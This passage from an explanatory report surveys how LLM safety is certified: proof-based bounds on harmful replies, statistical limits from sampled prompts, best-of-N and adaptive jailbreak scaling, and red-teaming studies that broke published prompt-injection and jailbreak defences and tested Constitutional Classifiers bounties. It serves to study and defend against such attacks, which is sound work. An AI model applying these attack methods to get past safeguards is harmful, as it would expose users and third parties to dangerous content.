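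The factor of 7.6 overstates what a developer gains over ordinary testing, because an ordinary tester counts harmful replies rather than adding up their probabilities. On the toxicity prompts, BEAVER proved that Gemma's replies were toxic at least 68% of the time on average. A tester who drew 30 replies to a prompt with that rate would expect about 20 toxic ones. If the true rate were 10%, the chance of seeing 20 or more would be less than one in a trillion, so a proof removes very little doubt when the rate of harm is this high.

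Since the 300 prompts were a random sample of a larger set of requests and contexts, the counts also support a statistical claim about the whole set. On privacy, the lower 95% confidence limit on the share of risky contexts is 42% or higher for every model. The paper's results do not support its introduction's claim that this figure holds for all three tasks. The corresponding minimum is 27% on code, and on toxicity it ranges from 14% for Qwen3 4B to 90% for Gemma. These percentages describe contexts drawn from one particular bank, and an attacker could write riskier ones.

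The privacy figure also depends on what the judge counts as a leak. A reply fails if it contains any address on the list, even if the address belongs to someone other than the person in the request. Each prompt includes five example addresses, so a model could fail just by repeating one of them, if that address is on the list.

### Why danger is easier to prove than safety

Even a prompt certified as safe in these tests may draw a harmful reply one time in ten. That limit would be far too high for weapon instructions, and lowering it is expensive. Wadhwa and colleagues reran the coding task on Qwen3 4B with smaller tolerances:

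| Tolerance | Model runs per prompt | Average gap between the limits | Open prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 220 | 0.393 | 176 |
| 0.001 | about 1,160 | 0.247 | 143 |
| 0.0001 | about 6,130 | 0.153 | 99 |

Each tenfold cut in the tolerance took about 5.3 times as many runs but divided the gap by only about 1.6. By crude extrapolation, narrowing the gap to one in a million would take about 10²² runs per prompt.

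Harmless replies are hard to certify because they vary so much. Wadhwa and colleagues also examined models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning is too long to search, so they sampled it and searched only the answer that followed. In the toxicity task, 301 of the 500 reasoning samples from a version of Qwen3 30B contained a decision to refuse. BEAVER certified the answer as risky in nine of those cases and as safe in only one. A refusal can continue in many phrasings, each with a probability below the tolerance, so most of the probability stayed unresolved even in these apparently safe cases.

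Reply length makes this worse. The tests capped replies at 16 tokens for privacy and 32 for the other tasks, and counted a reply that reached the cap as finished. Thirty-two tokens are enough for an email address or an insecure line of code, but a general-purpose model may write several pages, and the harmful part may come at the end.

The gap shrinks if the model picks its tokens less randomly. With a lower temperature and a choice of at most 20 tokens at each step, the average gap on code fell to 0.011 after about 305 runs, and only nine prompts remained unresolved. An operator who fixes these settings can verify them directly, but the proof covers only those settings, and anyone who downloads the model can change them. The method also needs the model's next-token probabilities, which the company running the model has but outsiders using its interface generally can't get.

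Other methods fall short of proof but can be used more widely. *C-SafeGen* (2026) gives a high-confidence upper limit on risk, as scored by a second model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates rare harms by sampling from a deliberately less safe version of the model and correcting for the difference.

### Proving only that harm is possible

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) give up on the upper limit and look only for harmful replies. The probabilities of the harmful replies they find can't add up to more than the true probability of harm, however they search the tree, so they can use a fallible method to guide the search without invalidating the proof.

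To guide the search, they average the model's internal activity over 64 harmful replies and over 64 harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other to get a direction associated with harm. The search prioritizes branches that are likely and whose activity points in that direction. If the direction is a poor guide, the search finds less, but what it finds is still valid.

On Phi-4 and a three-billion-parameter Llama model, ordinary sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful replies, so it could not show that the probability was above zero. With the same budget, the guided search proved lower limits of up to about one in a million, and failed only in the least random settings on Phi-4. At a million such requests a day, a lower limit of one in a million means at least one harmful reply a day on average. Some of the other limits were far too small to matter, such as 3.6 ×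 10⁻³⁴ in one setting, where sampling could not rule out a probability as high as 26%. Several tests judged harm by a list of forbidden words, so a reply that mentioned a listed word only to warn against it would count as harmful.

Nazeri and colleagues' method can prove that a prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe, because a search that finds no harmful reply leaves the lower limit on the probability of harm at zero. Wadhwa and colleagues tested their own version of the method against BEAVER on 50 toxicity prompts, with the same budget for each. It certified 20 prompts as risky for Gemma, while BEAVER certified 47. But the comparison used the 10% threshold, which suits BEAVER because it searches the most likely replies first. Nazeri and colleagues designed their method for harms so rare that their probability would fall below BEAVER's tolerance.

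One-sided proofs work best when the forbidden output has an exact definition. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model reproduces a passage from its training data with at most a few tokens changed. A program can check this by comparing the two texts, without any judgement about harm. Given the opening of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B continued it word for word with probability 14.3%, and including two near-copies raised the total to at least 35.8%. Memorised text has a high probability under the model, so a search that keeps the 20 or so most likely partial replies at each step tends to find it. Such a search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples, whereas reliably estimating a probability of 0.001 by sampling can take about 100,000 samples.

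### A limit that holds for every prompt

All of these proofs begin with a given prompt, but a jailbreaker chooses the prompt. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) proves a single limit that holds for every prompt. Its example is a health service's chatbot that should answer medical questions but never help with tax fraud, whatever anyone types.

The system contains two models. A large general model *L* sees the user's prompt *x* and proposes a reply *y*. A small guide model *G*, whose developers trained it only on medical text, never sees the prompt and just calculates how likely the reply would be as a piece of medical writing. The system accepts a reply of *N* tokens only if

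log₂( *L*(*y* | *x*) / *G*(*y*) ) ≤ *kN*,

where *k* is a threshold that the operator sets. If the reply fails, the general model tries again, up to *T* times, and then the system declines to answer.

The proof takes a few lines. If the rule rejects a reply, the system never gives it. If the rule accepts it, then *L*(*y* | *x*) is at most 2^(*kN*) · *G*(*y*), and the system has at most *T* chances to produce it. In both cases,

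probability of giving reply *y* ≤ 2^(*kN*) · *T* · *G*(*y*).

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side, so no prompt can raise the limit, not even one found by a long search.

Suppose that *k* = 3, *T* = 1, and the general model gives each token of a ten-token reply a probability of ½. If the guide gives each token of a medical reply a probability of 1/10, the ratio is 5 per token. Its base-2 logarithm is 2.3, which is below *k*, so the system accepts the reply. If the guide gives each token of some tax advice a probability of only 1/1,000, the ratio is 500 per token and the logarithm is 9, so the system rejects the reply. The limit for that tax reply is 2³⁰ × 10⁻³⁰, or about 10⁻²¹. An attacker who makes the general model more likely to give the advice raises the ratio further above the threshold. The system would accept the reply only if the attacker's prompt made the general model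 very unlikely to produce it.

Emde and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B and a guide about one-fortieth of its size, using general-knowledge answers as the forbidden replies. With a threshold that rejected 10% of good medical answers, 95% of the forbidden replies had a probability limit below 10⁻¹⁰. On a test of medical questions, the general model scored 73.4% without a certificate, 66.7% when every forbidden reply in the test set had to have a limit of 10⁻⁵, and 47.7% when the required limit was 10⁻¹⁰.

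These limits apply to each forbidden reply separately, but someone who wants tax advice doesn't care about its exact wording, and an astronomical number of replies may be suitable. Adding up the limits for all forbidden replies of length *N* gives 2^(*kN*) · *T* · *G*(*F*), where *G*(*F*) is the guide's total probability of writing any of them. With *k* = 3 and ten tokens, the total is useful only if *G*(*F*) is well below one in a billion. With 100 tokens, *G*(*F*) would have to be below about 10⁻⁹⁰, which is too small to confirm by sampling. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't calculate the total, and instead certify the worst case in a finite collection of forbidden replies.

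Even so, the approach suits a narrow assistant, because a guide model trained only on medical text assigns tax advice a lower probability than medical text. A general-purpose model isn't confined to one subject, so its guide would have to be trained on chemistry, fiction and programming, and would then assign a fairly high probability to much forbidden chemistry. The guide also doesn't receive the prompt. A good summary of a customer's contract contains names and figures that are very unlikely without the contract as context, so the rule would tend to reject it.

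Restricting a model to a narrow domain does not rule out harmful outputs within that domain. "Take the tablets with food" and "Never take the tablets with food" are both medical sentences, and Emde and colleagues expect that a small guide will often fail to tell such opposites apart. Similarly, if the guide for the school's tutoring assistant learned from hints about *Macbeth*, it might well block tax advice but not an essay on *Macbeth*, which would resemble its training data.

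Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, avoid defining a domain by comparing several general models. Their system tends to accept a reply only if enough of the models would have given it with similar probability, and otherwise abstains. For every prompt and every possible definition of harm, the total probability of a harmful reply is at most *R* times the average for the *s* safest models, where *R* is the maximum number of attempts and the operator chooses both numbers. This limits the total, which domain certification cannot do in practice, and it needs no judge. But the limit cannot be lower than the average risk of those *s* models. If *R* is 10 and they average one harmful reply in a million, the limit is one in 100,000. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to help less against jailbreaks, because some jailbreaks work on many models at once.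 If a jailbreak succeeds half the time on every model and *R* is still 10, the limit is 5, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

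## What does testing on sampled prompts establish?

Most proofs about a model's output cover one prompt at a time or require access to the model's token probabilities. Testers who want to know how a commercial system behaves across many prompts usually settle for a statistical bound, a limit on the failure rate inferred from a random sample. They only need to send prompts and read the answers.

### Counting failures

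Suppose a tester draws 10,000 prompts independently from some source and gets no harmful reply. The true failure rate *p* may still be above zero, because a system with a low failure rate will often pass such a test. The chance that *n* trials all come out clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a limit with 95% confidence, the tester finds the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

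If a model doesn't fail on any of n prompts sampled independently from a distribution, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate over that distribution is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. Ten thousand trials without a failure give a limit of about 0.03%. A limit of one in a million requires about three million such trials.

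Clopper and Pearson published the general method in 1934. If the tester sees *k* failures, the upper limit is the failure rate at which *k* or fewer failures would occur 5% of the time. For 10,000 trials, the limit is 0.030% with no failures, 0.047% with one, and 0.063% with two. The method is called exact because it uses the binomial distribution instead of a bell-curve approximation, which works badly for rare events.

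The formula assumes independent trials, and testers can easily break that assumption. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 always draws a harmful reply and the rest never do. A tester who sends 10,000 different prompts has less than a one in 20,000 chance of missing the problem. A tester who sends 100 prompts 100 times each also collects 10,000 replies, but has a 90% chance of missing it.

The prompts also have to be new to the system. If a developer fixes the failures from one test and reruns the same prompts, a clean result provides little evidence about other prompts. For this reason, *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), which uses the Clopper-Pearson limit to bound the share of attacks that a judge misses, splits its data into three parts: one to help generate candidate instructions for the judge, one to choose and certify them, and one for the final evaluation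 only.

The judge's false alarms add to the work of establishing a very low limit on the failure rate. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, people would have to read about 30,000 flagged replies from a perfectly safe system before they could conclude that three million trials contained no failures.

### Writing down where the prompts come from

A statistical limit is meaningless unless the source of the prompts is described precisely enough for somebody else to draw from it. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) present *Lumos*, a programming language for such descriptions. The user lists the ingredients of a prompt as points in a graph, links related ones, and writes a short program that picks some at random and assembles them. Lumos runs the program repeatedly, sends each prompt to the model, passes the replies to a judge and calculates the confidence interval. No run may affect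 a later one, so the judge has to start afresh each time.

One of Chaudhary and colleagues' programs tests models that answer questions about pictures by generating random road scenes in a driving simulator and asking whether the car can turn right. With 200 scenes per test, the 95% confidence interval for Qwen2-VL 7B's rate of correct answers was 78% to 88% in clear weather and 3% to 10% in heavy rain. Chaudhary and colleagues call the wrong answers unsafe, but the road was always clear, so a wrong answer meant advising against a turn the car could have made. The intervals are valid for the error that the program defines, and the reader has to check whether that error is the one that matters.

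The description also includes the model's settings. In a test of whether Qwen3 4B reveals private email addresses, sampling one reply per prompt put the rate of safe replies between 94% and 99%. Chaudhary and colleagues instead used BEAVER to bound the probability of a leak for each prompt, averaged over prompts, and found a safe rate between 52% and 76%. They attribute the difference to the model's default settings for choosing tokens, which applied to the sampled replies but not to the BEAVER analysis.

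Lumos grew out of earlier certificates for single properties. *Quantitative Certification of Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* bounds how often a model correctly answers questions about a text. *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced QuaCer-B, which bounds how often a model treats two prompts alike when they differ only in, say, the gender of the person mentioned.

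Conversations are harder to sample, because an attacker's next question may depend on the last reply. In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (2025), Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues took 68 forbidden goals in chemistry, biology and cybercrime and generated 100 milder questions related to each. They defined several ways to draw a random conversation from these questions. One picks questions at random and sometimes adds a known jailbreak, while another adapts each question to whether the model refused the last one. They drew 50 conversations for each goal and method, and GPT-4o judged whether any reply gave away the forbidden information. The table shows the median 95% interval for the attack success rate on the cybercrime goals.

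| Model | Random questions, some with a jailbreak | Adaptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3% | 39.3–68.2% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 56.5–83.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |

The interval for Nova Premier matches zero failures in 50 conversations. Its upper limit is 7.1% rather than 6% because a two-sided interval divides the 5% risk of error between its two ends. So even the best possible result in this test is consistent with a rate of one harmful conversation in 14. Claude Sonnet 4 did much worse against adaptive questions and DeepSeek-R1 did somewhat better, so neither method is harder for every model.

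### Attackers do not draw at random

All these intervals describe an average over a source of prompts that the tester chose, but an attacker can choose prompts from anywhere. Suppose one prompt in a billion gets the school's assistant to write a whole essay. A test with 10,000 random prompts will almost certainly find no failures, and the limit of 0.03% will be correct for the source tested. Then a pupil finds the prompt and posts it in a group chat, and by the next evening half the prompts the assistant receives are copies of it. The limit no longer applies, because the assistant's prompts no longer come from the source that was tested.

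In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) describe the same gap in tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task. Their certificates apply to deployment only if the agent's chance of success at each stage, whatever happened before it, is no higher than in the test. They call this the transport assumption and state that the test does not check it.

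One reply to the objection is that testers can build the distribution from attacks. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, a later version of the QuaCer-B work, put random text in front of prompts about men and women in various professions. In one version the text was a string of random tokens, and in another it was a random mixture of published jailbreaks with a few tokens altered. GPT-4's replies were unbiased 99.8% of the time without added text and 99.9% of the time with one well-known jailbreak in its original form. With the random mixtures, the average interval for the rate of unbiased replies was 80–96%. For Mistral 7B it was 22–42%, although that model had shown no bias without added text. Random variation around a fixed list of attacks therefore exposed a weakness in GPT-4 that the list alone would have missed. The models date from 2024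 or earlier, and the program that detected bias agreed with people in only 76% of cases.

Sampling from attacks still gives an average over attacks, and Chaudhary and colleagues say their certificates describe "average-case behavior". This limitation matters much less for bad results than for good ones, because an attacker can also draw from the tester's distribution. If adaptive conversations succeed at least 54% of the time against DeepSeek-R1, an attacker who uses the same method can expect to do about as well, and one with better ideas may do better. A success rate near zero doesn't show that attackers will fail, since they may know a technique that the tester left out.

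A random sample can be the right test for harm that doesn't involve an attacker. A developer who wants to know how often ordinary customers receive dangerous medical advice can sample from those customers' real questions, and the limit this sets on the rate will hold as long as they keep asking similar questions.

### Many tries

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each try succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *N* tries is

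1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

A failure rate of 0.01% sounds low, but over 10,000 tries it gives the attacker a 63% chance of success.

By the rule of three, 10,000 trials without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of 0.03% at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker with 10,000 tries succeeds 95% of the time. A clean test therefore gives almost no assurance against an attacker who can make as many tries as the tester did. To show that the attacker's chance of success is below 1%, the tester needs about 300 times as many clean trials as the attacker has tries, or three million for an attacker with 10,000.

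Repetition also weakens guarantees about long conversations. If each turn is safe with probability at least 99%, whatever came before, then multiplying these probabilities gives a simple guarantee that all 100 turns of a conversation are safe with probability at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) reports a guarantee about twice as high as the simple one, using patterns in how conversations move between topics.

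When a task has several stages, the risk depends on how much progress a failed attempt loses. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider an agent that has to pass four stages and has failed all ten tests at each. Ten failures are compatible with a success rate of about 9% per stage. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, these results are enough to certify, with 97.5% confidence, that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps the stages it has passed, the same results support that 1% limit for only 10 attempts. Their paper is about agents, not jailbreaks, but a jailbreaker who can save a promising conversation and retry only the last message has a similar advantage.

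In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues tested an attack that repeats a harmful request with random surface changes, such as different capitalisation. With up to 10,000 versions of each request, the attack succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to GPT-4o. The success rate rose with the number of tries along a curve smooth enough to extrapolate.

### When some requests are harder than others

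The formula for repeated tries assumes that every request is equally easy to unlock. In practice some requests give way almost at once and others hold out for thousands of tries. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the success probability per try varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β, and its mean is α/(α + β). The share of requests that remain unbroken after *N* tries is then

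*U*(*N*) = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + *N*) / ( Γ(β) Γ(α + β + *N*) ),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole.

For α = 1 and β = 99, the mean success probability is 1% and nearly everything cancels:

*U*(*N*) = 99 / (99 + *N*).

After 1,000 tries on each request, the attack has succeeded on 91% of requests and failed on 9% (99/1,099). If every request had exactly a 1% chance of success on each try, the attack would have succeeded on more than 99.99% of them.

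| Tries per request | Broken, Beta(1, 99) | Broken, every request at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.2% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 50.3% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 91.0% | 99.996% |
| 10,000 | 99.0% | almost 100% |

The two columns start at the same value, so a developer who measures only the average success rate of a single try can't tell the two cases apart. The columns then diverge because the easy requests in the first case are broken early, and the hard ones remain. Breaking 99% of requests takes about 9,800 tries per request in the first case and 459 in the second.

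For large *N*, the unbroken share shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−α). With α = 1, ten times as many tries leave a tenth as many requests unbroken, while with α = 0.4 they leave about 40%. A small α therefore means that the hardest requests hold out for longer. (Feng and colleagues describe this the other way round in one passage, but their formula is clear.)

A tester can estimate α from a modest number of tries *n* on each request and then extrapolate:

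*U*(*N*) ≈ *U*(*n*) × (*n*/*N*)^α.

Feng and colleagues tried this with three attacks, two models and two judges on 159 harmful requests. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which applies the repetition formula to each request's observed success rate, was off by 12.04 points. It predicts that any request with no successes in the first 100 tries will never succeed, so its estimates are too low.

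The ranking of attacks by success rate can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text did worse than a trained attack model, ADV-LLM, on the first try, but overtook it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 tries, random changes had succeeded on 93% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75%. A developer who tested each attack only once per request would have wrongly concluded that ADV-LLM was the greater threat.

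Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that a fixed exponent describes these attacks. In tests on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, the exponent rose from about 0.1 after two tries to more than 2 after a few hundred. A curve with a fixed exponent, fitted to the early tries, would therefore overstate how many requests remain unbroken after more tries. Biroli replaces the Beta distribution with one that has fewer extremely resistant requests. Using data from up to 100 tries to predict the share of requests still unbroken at up to 10,000, his law was typically off by a factor of 1.2. The Beta law, given the same data, was off by a factor of about 1.7 on one model and almost 2 on the other.

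Feng and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of ten and Biroli by a factor of 100, so they can both be right about their own range. Neither has much data on the requests that matter most at large *N*. Biroli used 400 requests, and once attacks have succeeded on nearly all of them, the curve depends on the one or two hardest. In most of his experiments, he added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt. An ordinary customer can't do this, but the pattern also held for changes to the text.

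The judge can affect such forecasts more than the choice of curve does. One of Biroli's judges flagged 4.4% of replies as harmful, while another flagged 0.3% of the same replies. When people checked a sample without knowing the verdicts, they agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. Such false alarms accumulate when a test tries each request thousands of times.

Both laws apply only to attackers who make independent random changes. Biroli excludes attacks such as PAIR, which use each refusal to revise the next prompt.

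### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

If a model passes a test on 10,000 prompts, the result doesn't show how close it came to failing on any of them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each prompt in a sample produces a given harmful behaviour, which may be one in a thousand for one prompt and one in a billion for another. Extreme value theory, which engineers use to predict the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records, suggests how the highest probability should grow with the size of the sample. The relation is close to a straight line on suitable logarithmic scales, so they fit a line to only the highest probabilities in the sample and extend it to larger samples.

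The forecasts covered up to 1,000 times as many prompts as the sample contained. Of the forecasts of the risk from the single worst prompt, 86% came within a factor of ten of the measured value. A developer can use forecasts this accurate to anticipate that a failure will probably appear in the first month after release, but not to distinguish a rate below one in a million from a rate of one in 100,000. The method also assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the sample, so it can predict the failures that a million more customers will run into by accident, but not those that a customer could find by deliberately looking for them.

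Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, look for ways to estimate rates too low to measure by counting. They asked how often very small transformers would choose a particular token when given random input. The true rates, which they measured using billions of runs, lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then tested how well each method could estimate these rates from about 65,000 runs. With ordinary sampling, the model would usually not choose the token even once in that many runs.

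Importance sampling, the more accurate of the two methods, draws inputs that make the rare token more likely, then gives those inputs less weight to correct for oversampling them. The other method fits a smooth distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and estimates the rare token's probability from the distribution's tail. Both methods were more accurate than counting how often the token appeared in ordinary samples.

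Importance sampling has to find some inputs that trigger the behaviour. If a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains a certain password, there are no near misses to guide the search, and the estimate will be close to zero however dangerous the model is. Extrapolating from internal numbers does not require such an input, but it relies on the researcher's assumption about the shape of the tail, which may be wrong when the trigger is a hidden password.

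## What does it show when red-teamers fail?

Developers also use red-teaming because a random sample of prompts does not show how a system holds up against someone trying to find its weak points. A successful attack is easy to interpret, but when every attack fails, the system may have no weakness of the kind the attackers were looking for, or they may have missed it. Which is more likely depends largely on how good the search was.

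### Twelve defences, attacked again

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences' inventors had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The defences were of four kinds. Prompting defences add instructions, for example by repeating the user's request after a document that may contain planted commands. Training defences show the model many attacks so that it learns to ignore them. Filters are separate classifiers that block suspicious text. Secret-knowledge defences rely on a hidden check. One, Data Sentinel, prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the document, and treats the document as hostile if the model fails.

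The attacks came from four families. Gradient attacks use the model's internal numbers to decide which tokens to change. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking language model by rewarding attempts that come closer to success. Search attacks keep a pool of promising attempts and have a language model rewrite them. For the fourth family, human attacks, more than 500 people joined an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they expected to work best. The table gives the main automated result for each defence.

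| Kind | Defence | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Search | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Search | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Search | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI | Search | 90% |
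| Filter | PromptGuard | Search | 94% |
| Filter | PIGuard | Search | 71% |
| Filter | Model Armor | Search | 90% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Reinforcement learning | over 80% |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | Search | 95% |

The attacks worked at least 90% of the time against ten of the twelve defences. The Data Sentinel figure is how accurately the hijacked model did the attacker's task instead of the user's, which was about as high as with no defence. Nasr and colleagues checked the successes by hand to make sure the attacks had not merely fooled the automated judge.

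A test can at best fail to show that a defence is broken, so a robustness claim is only as strong as the attempt to break the defence, and they want evaluators to try as hard as possible. They ask developers not to treat even their own attacks as a target, because surviving them is necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

At least one person in the competition succeeded in every scenario. The scenarios all tested prompt injection on the AgentDojo testbed, where an AI agent does simulated office work and some of the messages and files it reads contain planted instructions. In 29 scenarios that both the people and the search program attacked, the program succeeded in 69%. The contest was uneven because up to several hundred people tried each scenario, while the program had a single run of at most 800 queries. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other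 two did worse than the program. Part of the human advantage therefore came from the number and variety of people.

The model behind the defence also matters. Most search figures in the table are for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With GPT-5 Mini, the same program succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time, depending on the defence, and 75% of the time with no defence. The 47% was against Spotlighting, which marks the trusted parts of the prompt, so Spotlighting may have helped this model. Nasr and colleagues nevertheless expect that a larger budget would have broken GPT-5 Mini as well. They also think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

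### Why fixed attacks understate the risk

AgentDojo includes static attacks, written before anyone chose a defence to test. One of these never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. A tester who relied on it would have concluded that the undefended model was safe, and could not have told a useful defence from a useless one. Such tests are especially misleading when a developer has trained the defence on similar attacks. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time.

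In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how much attackers gain by adapting. Each of their 21 scenarios gives a model a task that involves text from an attacker, such as deciding whether to accept a scientific paper whose authors have put a forged reviewer's score in their reply. A second model plays the attacker and has up to 15 rounds. It sees the defender's earlier answers, but the defender has no memory of earlier rounds. Three leading models played both parts in 945 contests. In the opening round, the attackers succeeded 0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and 1% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Over 15 rounds, those rates rose to 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% respectively, and they were still rising when the contests ended.

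An attacker with 15 tries would do better than an attacker with one, even if it learned nothing between tries. To separate the effect of learning from the effect of extra tries, Jain and colleagues compared an attacker that could see its earlier tries with one that could not, giving each 15 tries in three scenarios. The attacker with a memory won 13 of 36 contests, and the attacker without one won none.

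They also saved the messages from 62 successful contests and replayed them. The messages worked again 67% of the time on the model they had beaten, but only 12% of the time on the other two. A library of attacks that beat one model can therefore make a different model look much safer than it is.

People adapt too. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) gave experienced red-teamers up to 30 minutes per attempt to talk a defended model into answering a harmful request. Against three defences, people succeeded on 52%, 75% and 88% of 240 requests. At least one of six automated attacks, each sending a single message, succeeded on 8%, 10% and 68%. The developers of a fourth defence, Cygnet, had reported 0% for every automated attack they tried, and people broke it on 70% of requests. Cygnet had the best automated results of the four, but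 people broke one of the others less often.

Developers also report static figures after repairing a weakness. On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A jailbreak technique had prompted the controls, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, and a new classifier blocks that technique "in over 99% of cases". This is good evidence that an attacker can't simply reuse the technique, but it doesn't show how an attacker would fare after studying the classifier and adapting the technique.

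### The Constitutional Classifiers tests

Some of the strongest evidence from failed attacks concerns Constitutional Classifiers, filters that Anthropic trains using a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a two-month bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. The researchers invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part, and told them how the system was built. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on all of ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. For most of the programme, participants could submit a jailbreak, learn which answers had passed, and try once more.

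The red-teamers spent an estimated 4,720 hours and sent in 113 reports. None of the reports answered all ten questions, although nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report answered more than five.

Simon Willison, a software developer, objected on his blog that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. The paper concentrates on universal jailbreaks on the grounds that an amateur weapon-maker would need reliable help at many steps and couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one. That is a reason to worry more about universal jailbreaks, but an expert stuck on one step needs only one answer. Sharma and colleagues do publish the partial successes, so readers with a different threat model can use them. More than 30 reports included an answer to the easiest question, and four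 included one to the hardest.

The system that withstood the bounty was a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude.ai, which made it impractical to deploy. Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version, which added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, and tested it with automatically generated jailbreaks, fewer than 5% of which succeeded. Some of those jailbreaks were new to the classifiers or designed to evade them, but no person was adapting the attacks to the system's replies. The paper therefore does not show that the practical version can withstand thousands of hours of attacks by people, as the prototype did.

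A public demonstration in February 2025 gave a different result. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which shares the paper's title, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, one with what the company judged to be a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline case. An automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, feedback a real attacker would not have had. The company also left the classifiers unchanged throughout, whereas in normal use it could have responded to attacks as they came in.

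In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran similar bounties, with eight questions, on four later systems. A high-risk jailbreak drew answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers, and a universal one drew answers to all eight.

| System | Queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
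| Separate filters for prompts and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter that reads the reply together with the prompt | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final system, which also monitors the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The final system refused only 0.05% of real traffic, and testers spent about 1,700 hours on it. This is better evidence than the first bounty, because the system that people failed to break was also one that a company could sell. Cunningham and colleagues describe it as the most robust of the four because it had the fewest high-risk jailbreaks per query, but the numbers are small. If the final system were exactly as easy to break as the two-stage system in the row above, testers would find 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 queries on average, and one or none about 48% of the time.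 The bounties also had different rules, and the filters protected different models.

### How much a failed search should change your mind

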